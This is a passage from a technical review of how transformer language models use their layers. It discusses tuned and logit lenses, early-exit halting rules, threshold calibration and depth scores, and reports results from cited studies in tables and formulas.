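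The tuned lens could produce common words even if the early layers had proposed nothing. Suppose the vector after layer 1 contained no information about the next token. The lens could then output only one fixed distribution $q$, and training would choose the $q$ closest on average to the model's final distributions $p_x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_x \,\Vert\, q) = \text{constant} - \sum_v \bar{p}(v)\log q(v), \qquad \bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_x[p_x]$$

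This is smallest when $q = \bar{p}$, the model's average prediction, whose top token is very common. If the hidden state contained no information about the model's prediction, the lens would therefore show "the" or a comma at every position.

Gupta and colleagues consider whether such a bias exists and offer three arguments against it. They point out that the same training objective applies at every layer, yet common words dominate only in the early ones. We would expect the same pattern if the lens falls back on the average when the vector contains little information. They also show that the average probability the lens gives each token matches the final layer's average. The equation predicts this match even for a vector that contains no information, so the match can't settle the question.

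In their third control, which is stronger, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B while cutting the influence of the token "the" on the training objective by a factor of 1,000. In the early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top token. This suggests that the bias toward "the" is in the vectors themselves, though the test covers only one token, and the lens may have learned to produce "the" from similar words that kept their full influence. Either way, a linear correction can extract little about the specific next word from the early layers.

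The plain logit lens errs in the other direction. In the early layers it mostly shows rare tokens, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure to decode these vectors at all. Belrose and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the lens's average prediction and the final layer's is 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differ by only 0.0068 bits.

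Kaplan shows what the missing information looks like in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, halfway through its 24 layers. Kaplan counted a reading as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability:

| Correction before the output step | Acceptable readings |
|---|---|
| none (logit lens) | 0.3–1.4% |
| rotation | 5–10% |
| rotation and one scaling factor | 35–47% |
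| trained matrix and offset | 61–78% |

At half depth, much of the answer was already present, but in coordinates that the output matrix could not decode. Replacing the trained correction matrix with a small neural network raised the share of tokens with acceptable readings only from 63.8% to 64.5%, so the remaining errors probably arise because later layers have yet to add information. The correction also has to be trained on the right kind of text, since a matrix trained only on prose gave acceptable readings for 66% of tokens in prose but only 17% in code.

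The choice of lens can move the apparent depth of an answer by many layers. In a worked example from *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a small model completes "best of times" with "worst". With the logit lens, the components behind this answer are legible only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows one of them promoting "worst" at layer 3. The logit lens can place an answer very late in instruction-tuned models too. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B on 5,000 prompts. The lens's top token matched the model's final prediction on 0.2% of prompts at layer 23 of 36, 6% at layer 28, 32% at layer 32 and 78% at layer 35. These figures don't distinguish answers the model had not yet computed from answers the lens could not read.

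A lens reading is also only a correlation, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes about the logit lens. A lens might use features of the vector that the model does not use. To test this for the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens's output in one layer of Pythia 410M, then erased each from the model's own vector by setting the component along it to its average value. The directions most important for the lens's output were also the most important for the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none was important only for the lens.

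Even a lens that uses the right features can misrepresent what a layer is doing, because it is trained to match the final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, found that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output when the model is working through unspoken steps. The study uses a different correction, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects present and later outputs on average over many prompts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crookedly hung painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", then switched in the last layers to "edly", the next token of the copied sentence. The tuned lens is reasonable for finding when the next token becomes predictable,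 but it may hide what the middle layers are computing.

### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

A later layer can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, produced this effect by giving models classification examples with systematically wrong labels, followed by a new item to classify. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, using the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was nearly the same after wrong examples as after correct ones. At what they call the critical layers, accuracy after wrong examples fell below accuracy after correct ones. In GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

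They then switched off either everything in the later layers or only one type of sublayer. The cut came after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX:

| Model | Labels in the examples | Full model | Late layers off | Late attention off | Late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | wrong | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | wrong | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
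| GPT-NeoX | wrong | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain is clear for GPT-J and negligible for GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J, nearly all of it comes from attention. Halawi and colleagues traced the effect to a few late heads that attend to and copy the labels of similar earlier examples. On average, removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and wrong examples.

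The effect also appeared in the three instruction-tuned models they tested and in Llama2-7B, where stopping after 19 layers beat the full model on all 14 datasets. Belrose and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, which the logit lens can't read well. On a test of sentence meaning, when the prompt contained wrong examples, accuracy peaked before the middle of the model and fell to chance by the last layer.

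Two details limit what this means for early exit. Halawi and colleagues used calibrated accuracy, which for two labels measures how often the correct label's probability is above its median over the dataset. The correct label can meet this test without being the top token, so a model that exited at that layer might have written something else. Also, the full model is wrong only relative to the real labels, since it has followed the pattern in its prompt, which is often what a user wants.

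Later work found the same reversal without misleading prompts. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word. With the possible answers limited to 1, 2 and 3, the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and most of the instruction-tuned ones scored about 40%. Yet a linear classifier trained on the vectors at the word's last token recovered the count more than 80% of the time at most layers. When a model answered wrongly, its last layer strongly raised the probability of its usual answer, by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1". The instruction-tuned and larger models showed a similar pattern.

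Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count and then suppress it. Their evidence for the suppression is better than their evidence that the models compute the count. They trained their classifier on correct counts, so it may have worked out the answer from spelling information that the model never turned into a count. The classifier was also less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. They applied the logit lens to cases in which the final answer was wrong, so the wrong answer had to overtake the right one at some layer. The useful finding is that this happens mainly in the last two layers. To show that early exit would help, they would need to find a middle layer where the correct digit is the top token.

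*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) avoids the problem of training a classifier on correct answers. It uses sequences from an artificial random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. Tuned-lens readings from early-to-middle layers came closer to these probabilities than the model's output did. The lens was trained only to imitate the final layer, so the better prediction can't have come from the lens. The last layers may shift the output towards patterns learned from ordinary text, which usually help but don't fit this process.

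*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports a related advantage for middle layers. On 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2–16% on average. But these tasks use a layer's vector as a summary of a text, so the results don't show that a middle layer would predict the next token better.

In some settings, errors usually arise without a late reversal. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 recordings that a model interpreted correctly from the sound but wrongly from its own written caption. The wrong interpretation typically formed at about the depth where correct ones first appear, and the model never revised it, so stopping earlier would not have helped. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses early exit to protect models from misleading prompts,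 but only from layer 16 of 32 onward, because earlier layers were often very confident in wrong answers.

### What early exit would need to reproduce the full model's text

If a model exits early and always writes its most probable token, its text is certain to match the full model's when two conditions hold at every step. The early layer's top token must be the one the full model would choose, and the key-value cache must contain what the full model would have stored. Each step then starts from the same state as in the full model. If the model samples its tokens instead, the early layer must match all of the full model's probabilities, not just its top token.

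The first condition is hard to check without running the remaining layers. Let $z_i$ be the early logit of the top token $i$, and let $\Delta z_i$ be the change that the remaining layers would make to it. Token $i$ stays on top only if, for every other token $j$,

$$z_i - z_j > \Delta z_j - \Delta z_i$$

Only the left side is known at the exit. A confidence rule relies on a large lead usually being safe, but for long texts it must almost always be safe, because even rare per-token errors add up.

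The results of Kaplan's arithmetic tests fell far short of this. Three instruction-tuned models answered all 60 problems correctly at full depth. With a trained lens at half depth and a confidence rule that let 55–78% of tokens exit early, they solved between 10 and 28. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only 12, even though 87% of its early readings on this kind of problem were acceptable. Only about five of the roughly 200 tokens in an answer contained the result, so errors in those five hardly affected the average. In one case, the model introduced the calculation sensibly and then wrote "Miles: 1000", a number that was not in the problem.

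Mistakes also make later mistakes more likely. When Kaplan made a small Qwen model generate every token from layer 12 of 24, the text stayed coherent for about eight tokens. The lens was trained on text written by the full model and was least reliable on text that had started to drift. Retraining it on the drifting text lowered perplexity from 178 to 16, but the generated text still became incoherent after about nine tokens.

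A perfect halting rule would remove these errors, but it might not save much computation. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that has the final logits in advance and stops once the current ones are similar enough. They looked for the largest share of layers the rule could skip while lowering accuracy by no more than about 5%. Llama2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layers on MMLU and 2.1% on GSM8K, while Qwen3-8B could skip only 0.1% and 0.6%. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models have less potential for early exit.

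Their rule is stricter than necessary for reproducing a text, because it compares the logits of the whole vocabulary. A rule given only the final top token could stop at the first layer where that token ranks first. The match rates in *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* imply that such a rule would skip at least 2.9 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers on average, or about 8%. With a tuned lens, it could probably skip more.

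When the final answer isn't known in advance, the dependable way to get the same text as the full model is to draft tokens with the early layers and check them with the later ones, as *LayerSkip* does, discarding the draft from the first mismatch onward. This can save time because the model loads its weights once to check several tokens. Every layer still runs, so the method shows how often the early layers predict the full model's choice, but it doesn't show that the model could reliably make that choice without the later layers.

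## How far does the halting threshold decide which layers count as used?

A halting rule compares a measurement with a number that the experimenter picks. The 30% layer usage of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU therefore depends on the norm rule and the setting α = 0.8 as well as on the model. A different α, or a rule that measures something other than the norm, would give a different figure for the same model and questions.

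### One set of lengths, several usage figures

The earlier five-layer example, with lengths of 10, 14, 15, 15.5, 18 and 30, shows the effect of α. Dividing a layer's change in length by the gap between the largest and smallest changes so far gives the highest α at which the norm rule still counts the layer as used:

| Layer | Change | Gap so far | Highest α at which it counts | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
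|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | any | used | used | used |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | void | void | used |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.14 | void | void | void |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.71 | void | used | used |
| 5 | 12 | 11.5 | any | used | used | used |

The rule counts two of the five layers as used at α = 0.8, three at 0.5 and four at 0.2, even though the lengths don't change. The "highest α" column contains more information than any set of labels, and a study could easily report it for real layers.

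Shemiranifar tested how much α matters on BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading test, with values from 0.1 to 1.0. At the main setting of 0.8, masking the voids lowered all three models' scores:

| Model | Full model | Voids masked | Layers used, prompt | Layers used, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.38 | 75.92 | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 84.98 | 83.18 | 71% | 66% |
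| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.40 | 83.81 | 36% | 36% |

Layer usage necessarily falls as α rises. Accuracy generally falls too for Llama and Mistral, but Qwen's generally rises and peaks at α = 1.0, where the model uses only about 20% of its layers, or five to six of 28.

Qwen's curve is odd because a low α masks few layers apart from those that shorten the vector, so accuracy should be close to the full model's there and fall as masking gets heavier. It's also hard to see why the layers that survive at α = 1.0 would be the right ones for reading a passage. Once any layer has shortened the vector, the threshold at that setting is the largest increase so far minus a negative number, so no later layer can reach it and count as used. Perhaps lightly masked models suffer because many layers run on vectors with a few updates missing. But an error in the mask could also produce this curve, so the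 result needs the code checks described earlier before anyone treats it as a fact about Qwen.

### Confidence and how to calibrate it

Most early-exit systems measure how strongly an intermediate layer's prediction favours one token. Schuster and colleagues compared two such scores with a similarity score in their 8-layer encoder-decoder model. The first, *softmax response*, is the gap between the two highest token probabilities when the output step is applied to the current vector. The second comes from a small linear classifier trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the last layer's. The similarity score, *hidden-state saturation*, is the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the latest layer, so it doesn't involve predicting a token.

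A score of 0.9 means something different on each of these scales. To compare them, Schuster and colleagues fixed how far the text could differ from the full model's and looked for the lowest threshold that stayed within this tolerance. The search starts near 1 and lowers the threshold in small steps. At each step, the model answers $n$ calibration prompts, which give an average difference $\hat{E}$ on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true average difference were above the tolerance $r$, the chance of measuring one this small would be at most

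$$p = e^{-2n\,\max(0,\; r-\hat{E})^2}$$

The search ends at the first threshold where $p$ exceeds 0.05 and keeps the previous threshold. Testing every threshold and keeping the lowest that passed would be less safe, because a bad threshold could pass by chance.

With a tolerance of 0.1 and 1,000 prompts, an average difference of 0.06 passes ($p$ = 0.04) and 0.07 fails ($p$ = 0.17). With 4,000 prompts, even 0.08 passes. A larger calibration set therefore permits a lower threshold, which makes the model appear to need fewer layers. Schuster and colleagues use a tighter bound in practice, but a larger calibration set has the same effect there.

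The table shows the average number of decoder layers per token, out of eight, after calibration:

| Task | Tolerance | Softmax response | Saturation | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.1 | 5.73 | 8.00 | 7.16 |
| | 0.25 | 2.62 | 7.97 | 4.51 |
| English–French translation | 0.1 | 3.35 | 7.68 | 5.50 |
| | 0.25 | 1.76 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.1 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
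| | 0.25 | 1.03 | 2.00 | 1.37 |

On news summaries, the share of layers used ranges from a third to 100%, depending on the score and the tolerance. With the saturation score, the number of layers used can't go below 2.00, because the score needs two layers to compare.

The rule described earlier that was given the final token in advance stopped after only about 1.5 layers on the summaries, 1.3 on translation and 1.2 on the questions. So for most of the 5.73 layers in the first row, the final token was probably already ranked first, and the model continued because its confidence was still below the threshold. These layers count as used, but they ran more because of the threshold than because the task required them.

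The threshold can also change within a response. A wrong token near the beginning does more damage than one near the end, because more text depends on it. Schuster and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold as the text grew. For token $t$ of at most $N$, with a base threshold $\tau$, they used

$$\tau_t = 0.9\,\tau + 0.1\,e^{-4t/N}$$

on summaries and translation. A base of 0.8 gives 0.82 at the start and 0.72 at the end. This offered finer control than a single threshold, for which a small step towards fewer layers could cost more than ten points of similarity to the full model's text. But it also means that late tokens may exit sooner than early ones even if they are no easier, so anyone comparing layer usage across positions has to correct for it.

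*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) points out that experiments with the method mostly used small decoders and that calibration needs extra data and time. The guarantee also covers only the average difference over prompts like those in the calibration set, so individual responses can be much worse.

### False confidence in shallow layers

A single threshold for all layers works well only if a given confidence is about equally reliable at every depth. Wen and Feng (2026) give a counterexample in *SpecBound*. They read a prediction after every layer while a model wrote a travel blog about Hawaii. The predictions for most tokens settled early, but for a few difficult tokens, such as "tropical", shallow layers gave a high probability to a wrong token, and a confidence rule would have stopped at those layers.

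Wen and Feng suggest that this happens because pretraining corrects only the last layer's prediction. Their method of reading each layer's prediction may also contribute. They trained a separate output matrix for each layer for 20 epochs on 68,000 conversations, and a matrix that overfits its training text tends to be overconfident on new text.

Their remedy divides the logits by a temperature that is highest in the first layers and falls to 1 at the last:

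$$T_\ell = 1 + \beta\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) \qquad \text{confidence}_\ell = \max\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_\ell}{T_\ell}\right)$$

They write α for the strength $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the α of the norm rule. The main experiments use $\beta$ = 0.2 and an exit threshold of 0.55. How much the temperature lowers the confidence depends on where the rest of the probability lies. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.6 before the correction, in a model with 32 layers:

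| Rest of the probability | Layer 4 | Layer 16 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on one rival token | 0.585 | 0.591 | 0.598 |
| spread evenly over 1,000 tokens | 0.335 | 0.436 | 0.557 |

A token with one competing candidate can exit at any of these layers, while a token with a thousand weak competitors exits only near the end of the stack. The correction therefore mainly delays predictions with many unlikely alternatives, and it would have little effect when a shallow layer splits its probability between two wrong words.

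Wen and Feng use early exits only for drafting, as *LayerSkip* does, so a false exit wastes time but doesn't change the text. They chose the settings that made generation fastest on Vicuna-7B, a moderate threshold with a small $\beta$, and they stop every draft by layer 10. Their exit layers therefore show where exiting early is likely to save time overall, not how many layers a token needs.

Confidence halfway through a model is still a fairly good guide to whether a reading is acceptable by the full model's standard. Kaplan sorted readings at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct into tenths by confidence. From the lowest tenth to the highest, the share of acceptable readings rose from 6% to 92% on explanatory prose and from 32% to 99% on arithmetic problems. Even in the highest tenth, about one in twelve prose readings was unacceptable.

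### When every token "exits early" at the last layer

Other systems stop when a token's vector has nearly reached its final direction. *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) places a small trained router after every fourth layer. For training, a token counts as converged at a layer if its vector there has a cosine similarity above 0.98 with its vector after the last layer. When the model runs, a token exits at the first router whose score passes a second threshold, usually 0.85.

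Jaber and Jaber ran 339,853 tokens through a 32-layer model, DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, and report that every one converged at layer 31, which they call the penultimate checkpoint. They found the same at layer 35 of the 36-layer Qwen3 8B and at layer 11 of the 12-layer GPT-2. But they count layers from 0, so layer 31 is the last of the 32, and their algorithm uses the vector that layer outputs. Labelling a token as converged there therefore means comparing the final vector with itself. The similarity is 1 for any token in any model, and a token that exits there has skipped no layers.

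This changes what their headline figures mean. On 16 prompts with 322 tokens in total, 100% of the tokens exited early, but 306 exited at layer 31 and the other 16 at layer 11. Counting layer 31 as 32 layers and layer 11 as 12, the average depth is 31.0 of 32 layers, a reduction of about 3%. When the same model wrote a solution to a word problem, 98–99.6% of its tokens exited, all at layer 31. The system also ran every layer in all of these tests, and only then selected which layer's vector to read.

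The exits at layer 11 are hard to reconcile with the training labels. If no token converged before layer 31, the layer-11 router was trained only on negative examples and should almost never allow an exit. The documentation in RightNow AI's *TIDE* code repository more cautiously states that tokens converge "by" layer 31, so a few may have converged sooner.

These were most likely the first tokens of each prompt, because their number equals the number of prompts and stayed at 16 when Jaber and Jaber lowered the exit threshold from 0.85 to 0.50. The first token can attend only to itself. If every prompt begins with the same start marker, as is usual for Llama models, that token's vector at layer 11 is identical in all 16 prompts, so the router makes the same decision each time. Qwen3 normally adds no such marker, so its first tokens differ between prompts. None exited before the last layer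 at a threshold of 0.85, while at 0.50 eleven exited at layer 11 and five at layer 23, again 16 in total.

The tokens that exit early may be mostly first tokens, which often have massive activations that set their vectors apart from those of ordinary words. If so, the early exits provide little evidence about how many layers easy words need. Listing the tokens that exited would show whether this explanation is right.

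Jaber and Jaber expect that a lower similarity threshold, such as 0.95 or 0.90, would label more tokens as converged at earlier layers. It probably would, but the number of layers counted as used would then result from that choice. Yoo, Malla and colleagues (2026) make this dependence explicit in *ADEPT*. Their rule compares a token's current direction with the sum of its earlier directions, and they set its thresholds to cut computation by 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25%. Because such an experiment fixes layer usage in advance, its only finding is the resulting quality.

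The exit layer also depends on how often the rule checks. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that stops when the entropy of the prediction (its spread over possible tokens) falls below a threshold, but checks only every $N$ layers. A prediction that passes the test from layer 9 onward exits at layer 9 if the system checks every layer, but at layer 12 if it checks every fourth layer. The system picks $N$ to maximise speed.

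### A threshold for each kind of text

Instead of looking for one threshold that is safe everywhere, Kaplan calibrated a separate one for each kind of prompt. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a token could exit after layer 14 of 28 if the probability of its top token exceeded the threshold. Kaplan chose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the early tokens were acceptable, by the same criterion as in the lens experiments. A threshold that was safe for all seven kinds of prompt had to be 0.98, because of the Chinese explanations. The table converts four of the exit rates into layer usage, given that a token that exits runs half the layers:

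| Prompts | Own threshold | Exit rate at 0.98 | Exit rate at own threshold | Layer usage at 0.98 | Layer usage at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.30 | 50.4% | 96.4% | 75% | 52% |
| Extracting facts | 0.62 | 30.0% | 66.9% | 85% | 67% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 9.1% | 21.8% | 95% | 89% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 96% | 96% |

Changing only the threshold shifts layer usage for arithmetic by 23 points. The four kinds of prompt rank in the same order in both columns, so a comparison between tasks can still hold when a different threshold changes the figures.

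The arithmetic row also shows that the chosen threshold depends heavily on what the calibration is meant to preserve. The arithmetic failures described earlier happened at a threshold of 0.7, which is much stricter than the 0.30 that is safe for these problems by Kaplan's criterion. Raising the threshold to 0.85 increased this model's correct answers only from 10 to 11 out of 60. It helped the two larger models more, from 12 to 34 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28 to 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. If Kaplan had calibrated on correct answers, all three models would have needed thresholds above 0.85, and arithmetic would no longer look like the task that needs the fewest layers.

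Thresholds don't transfer between models. Wei and colleagues simulated a rule that has the final logits in advance, and its best similarity threshold on MMLU was 0.70 for Llama2-7B, 0.91 for Llama3-8B and 0.96 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Although gpt-oss-20b had the strictest threshold, it skipped 7.3% of its layers, while Llama3-8B skipped 0.2%. Each test used 100 prompts, so a few lucky answers could have shifted these values.

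### Do the rules stop at the same tokens?

The six-layer toy model from the first section shows how differently the rules can behave. The full model answers "yes".

| Rule | Setting | What runs | Layers used | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (norm rule) | α = 0.8 | all but layer 3 | 5 of 6 | no |
| Similarity of a layer's output to its input | at least 0.85 | layer 0 | 1 of 6 | yes |
| | at least 0.99 | layers 0–2 | 3 of 6 | no |
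| Confidence (gap between the two probabilities) | at least 0.4 | layer 0 | 1 of 6 | yes |
| | at least 0.5 | layers 0–4 | 5 of 6 | yes |

The stricter similarity threshold gives the wrong answer and the looser one gives the right answer, because the vector barely changes at layer 2, just before layer 3 changes the prediction. *Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point* proposes a stronger test for convergence, which requires updates to be small and successive updates to point in similar directions. This test would be less likely to stop at a brief lull like this one, though a later layer could still change the answer.

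Real models show a similar disagreement. Wei and colleagues tested three versions of their rule on Qwen3-8B, using GSM8K. With the version that compared a layer's logits with the final ones, low thresholds skipped many layers but ruined accuracy, while high thresholds avoided that loss but didn't skip many layers. The versions that compared the vectors or the ten most probable tokens maintained accuracy at every threshold but skipped hardly any layers. They also found that the similarity between a layer's vector and the final one varies little from token to token, so at any given threshold, a rule based on it will stop at about the same depth for every token.

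The most direct evidence comes from Kaplan, who tested substitutes for confidence that need less compute at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The similarity between neighbouring layers had a rank correlation between −0.12 and 0.11 with whether the early token was acceptable. With the same share of tokens exiting, choosing them by similarity did no better than choosing them at random. Three measures of confidence (the top probability, its lead over the second and the entropy) gave results within about two percentage points of one another. Since confidence predicts acceptable tokens well and similarity doesn't, the two must often choose different tokens.

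A linear classifier applied directly to the vector came in between. Given a random acceptable reading and a random unacceptable one, the classifier scores the acceptable one higher 59–75% of the time, compared with 78–85% for confidence. Confidence also ranked above the classifier in the older encoder-decoder model.

None of these experiments compares the norm rule with a confidence rule on the same tokens. Such a comparison would have to correct for chance agreement, because two unrelated rules that each let 90% of tokens exit will agree on 82% of them.

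### What to report with a usage figure

A study of layer usage should report usage and task score at every threshold tested, and should choose any preferred threshold on separate data. The thresholds should include one at which no layers are skipped, where the score has to match the full model's. It also helps to measure usage on both fixed text and text the model generates, because changing the threshold changes the generated text. When Kaplan raised the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.7 to 0.85, the exit rate on arithmetic problems rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, although a stricter threshold can only reduce exits on a fixed text.

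Alongside the curve, the study should report agreement with the full model, both for single tokens and for finished answers. The settings that ruined arithmetic would have looked acceptable on token agreement alone. For finished answers, the study should count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. It should also report the average number of layers used per token and whether the computer actually skipped the others, so that readers don't mistake an exit rate of 100% for a large saving.

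The comparison most often missing from studies is a baseline that skips the same number of layers without using the rule. This baseline can be surprisingly hard to beat. In the experiments of Schuster and colleagues, the saturation score often did worse than stopping every token at the same layer. Confidence did much better in Kaplan's test. With half the full model's computation, it gave a perplexity of 3.2, compared with 14.4 for running the full model on a fixed schedule of every second or fourth token.

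Random skipping is the simplest baseline, but evenly spaced skipping is harder to beat. *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* compared both with early exit in OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model fine-tuned on instructions. With the same number of layers running, evenly spaced skipping kept the final vector closest to the full model's, and early exit left it furthest away. Early exit did best on the intermediate vectors that fill the key-value cache, so a study that measures only the next token will miss this advantage.

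Shuffling a rule's decisions among the tokens tests whether the rule picks the right tokens, because each layer still runs as often as before but for different tokens. If the score stays the same, the rule skips layers that the model can usually do without, and its decisions about individual tokens contribute nothing. Neither baseline can test this, because both also change which layers run.

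## Do harder inputs use more layers?

An ordinary language model can't add layers for a difficult question, but it could compute the answer in later layers or spread the computation over more of them. Curth and colleagues call this adaptive depth use, meaning that a model relies on more depth as tasks get harder. If models do this, an early-exit depth that is safe for easy inputs would be too shallow for hard ones.

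Csordás and colleagues (2025) looked for adaptive depth use in ordinary trained models and found none, as did Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*. Curth and colleagues (2026) found some, mostly in larger models and in models they had fine-tuned on the task. None of these models has a trained router that can skip layers, so the question is only where in the full stack the computation happens.

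### Late layers matter for the current token, not for later ones

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with the base model Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and took most of their measurements on ten GSM8K problems. For each layer, they divided the length of its update by the length of the vector it joins:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l\rVert_2}$$

This relative contribution is fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle, especially in the attention sublayers, and rises again in the last few layers. The cosine between the update and the vector changes sign at about the same place, from mostly negative in the first half (except in the earliest layers) to mostly positive in the second. They interpret this as the model shifting from erasing features to strengthening them. The growth of the residual stream would explain the drop in relative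 contribution, but not the change of sign.

They then skipped one layer $s$ and measured how much each later layer $l$ changed what it adds:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert_2}$$

A bar marks a value from the run that skips layer $s$. If layer $l$ normally adds (2, 0) but adds (1.5, 0.5) after the skip, the relative change is 0.35. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that the measure would still detect a layer the model needs only rarely.

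A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Those tokens pass through every layer, so the skip can affect them only through attention.

| Skipped layer | Effect on later layers, all tokens | Effect on predictions, all tokens | Effect on later layers, later tokens only | Effect on predictions, later tokens only |
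|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the first half | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| in the second half | weak | about as strong | almost none, except for a few layers near the top | minimal |

A layer in the second half therefore matters for the token the model is about to predict and hardly at all for the tokens after it. The output step reads the final vector directly, so a late update can change the current prediction without passing through another layer. The update can affect later tokens only if it changes a key or value in a higher layer. The last layer has none above it, so it can't affect later tokens if the text is held fixed. But a lack of higher layers can't explain why the effect on later tokens drops in the middle of the model, where about 40 layers remain above.

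Keeping the largest effect makes this result stronger, because a small maximum means that no token in the ten problems depended much on those layers. The result also fits the earlier finding that filling the cache by copying an exited token's vector to the layers above barely hurt a small encoder-decoder model's summaries.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the model builds intermediate results and the second half refines the current prediction. The logit lens supports this, since its readings start to converge on the final prediction at about the same depth. But "refine" can understate the importance of the late layers. Qwen2.5-7B's arithmetic depends on layer 23, which is well into the second half. The measurement also holds the text fixed, so it doesn't capture how a wrong token damages the rest of an answer.

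The pattern is common but not universal. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, every layer mattered somewhat more for later predictions, but the contrast between the halves remained. In Qwen3-32B, the early layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens, and most of the integration across tokens began around layer 40 of 64. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan et al., 2026) applied the same kind of test to seven families of protein models and mostly found that late layers had weak effects there too. In one family, ESM3, the earliest layers had the weakest effects instead.

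### The depth score

To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues summarised these effects in one number. If $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens, the depth score is the average layer number, weighted by effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2.0. With effects of 3, 3, 2 and 2, it would be 2.3. Doubling all four effects would leave the score unchanged, because it measures how the effects are distributed across layers, not how large they are.

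They computed it for the difficulty levels of MATH and for MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops, where a hop is one fact the model has to look up to reach the answer. They used 20 random examples for each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops in any of the Llama and Qwen3 models they tested.

They also examined individual prompts by replacing one token's vector at a given layer with an average, uninformative vector. If a model solved a sum step by step through its layers, the numbers for later steps should stay important until later layers. In the Llama models, all the numbers instead stopped mattering at about the middle layer. The Qwen models used more layers, but the numbers for later steps didn't stay important for longer there either.

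*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decodes intermediate vectors from questions with two to four hops by inserting them into a separate prompt and recording which entities the model then names. In Llama 3, at the last token of four-hop questions, the final answer first appeared at about layer 4 on average, while the entity reached by the first hop first appeared at about layer 19. Solving the hops in order would produce nearly the reverse. However, because the figures use the earliest layer at which an entity appears, they may include common answers that appeared by chance.

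The depth-score comparison has three weaknesses that could hide adaptation. The score counts only effects on later tokens, so it misses the work for which the late layers matter most. It also uses the largest effect over tokens and prompts, so layer 50 can get the same high value when one token in the easy set depends heavily on it as when a hundred tokens in the hard set do. Finally, the difficulty levels in MATH describe whole problems, and a hard problem may just have a longer solution whose individual steps are no harder to predict.

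### Base, instruction-tuned and long-reasoning models

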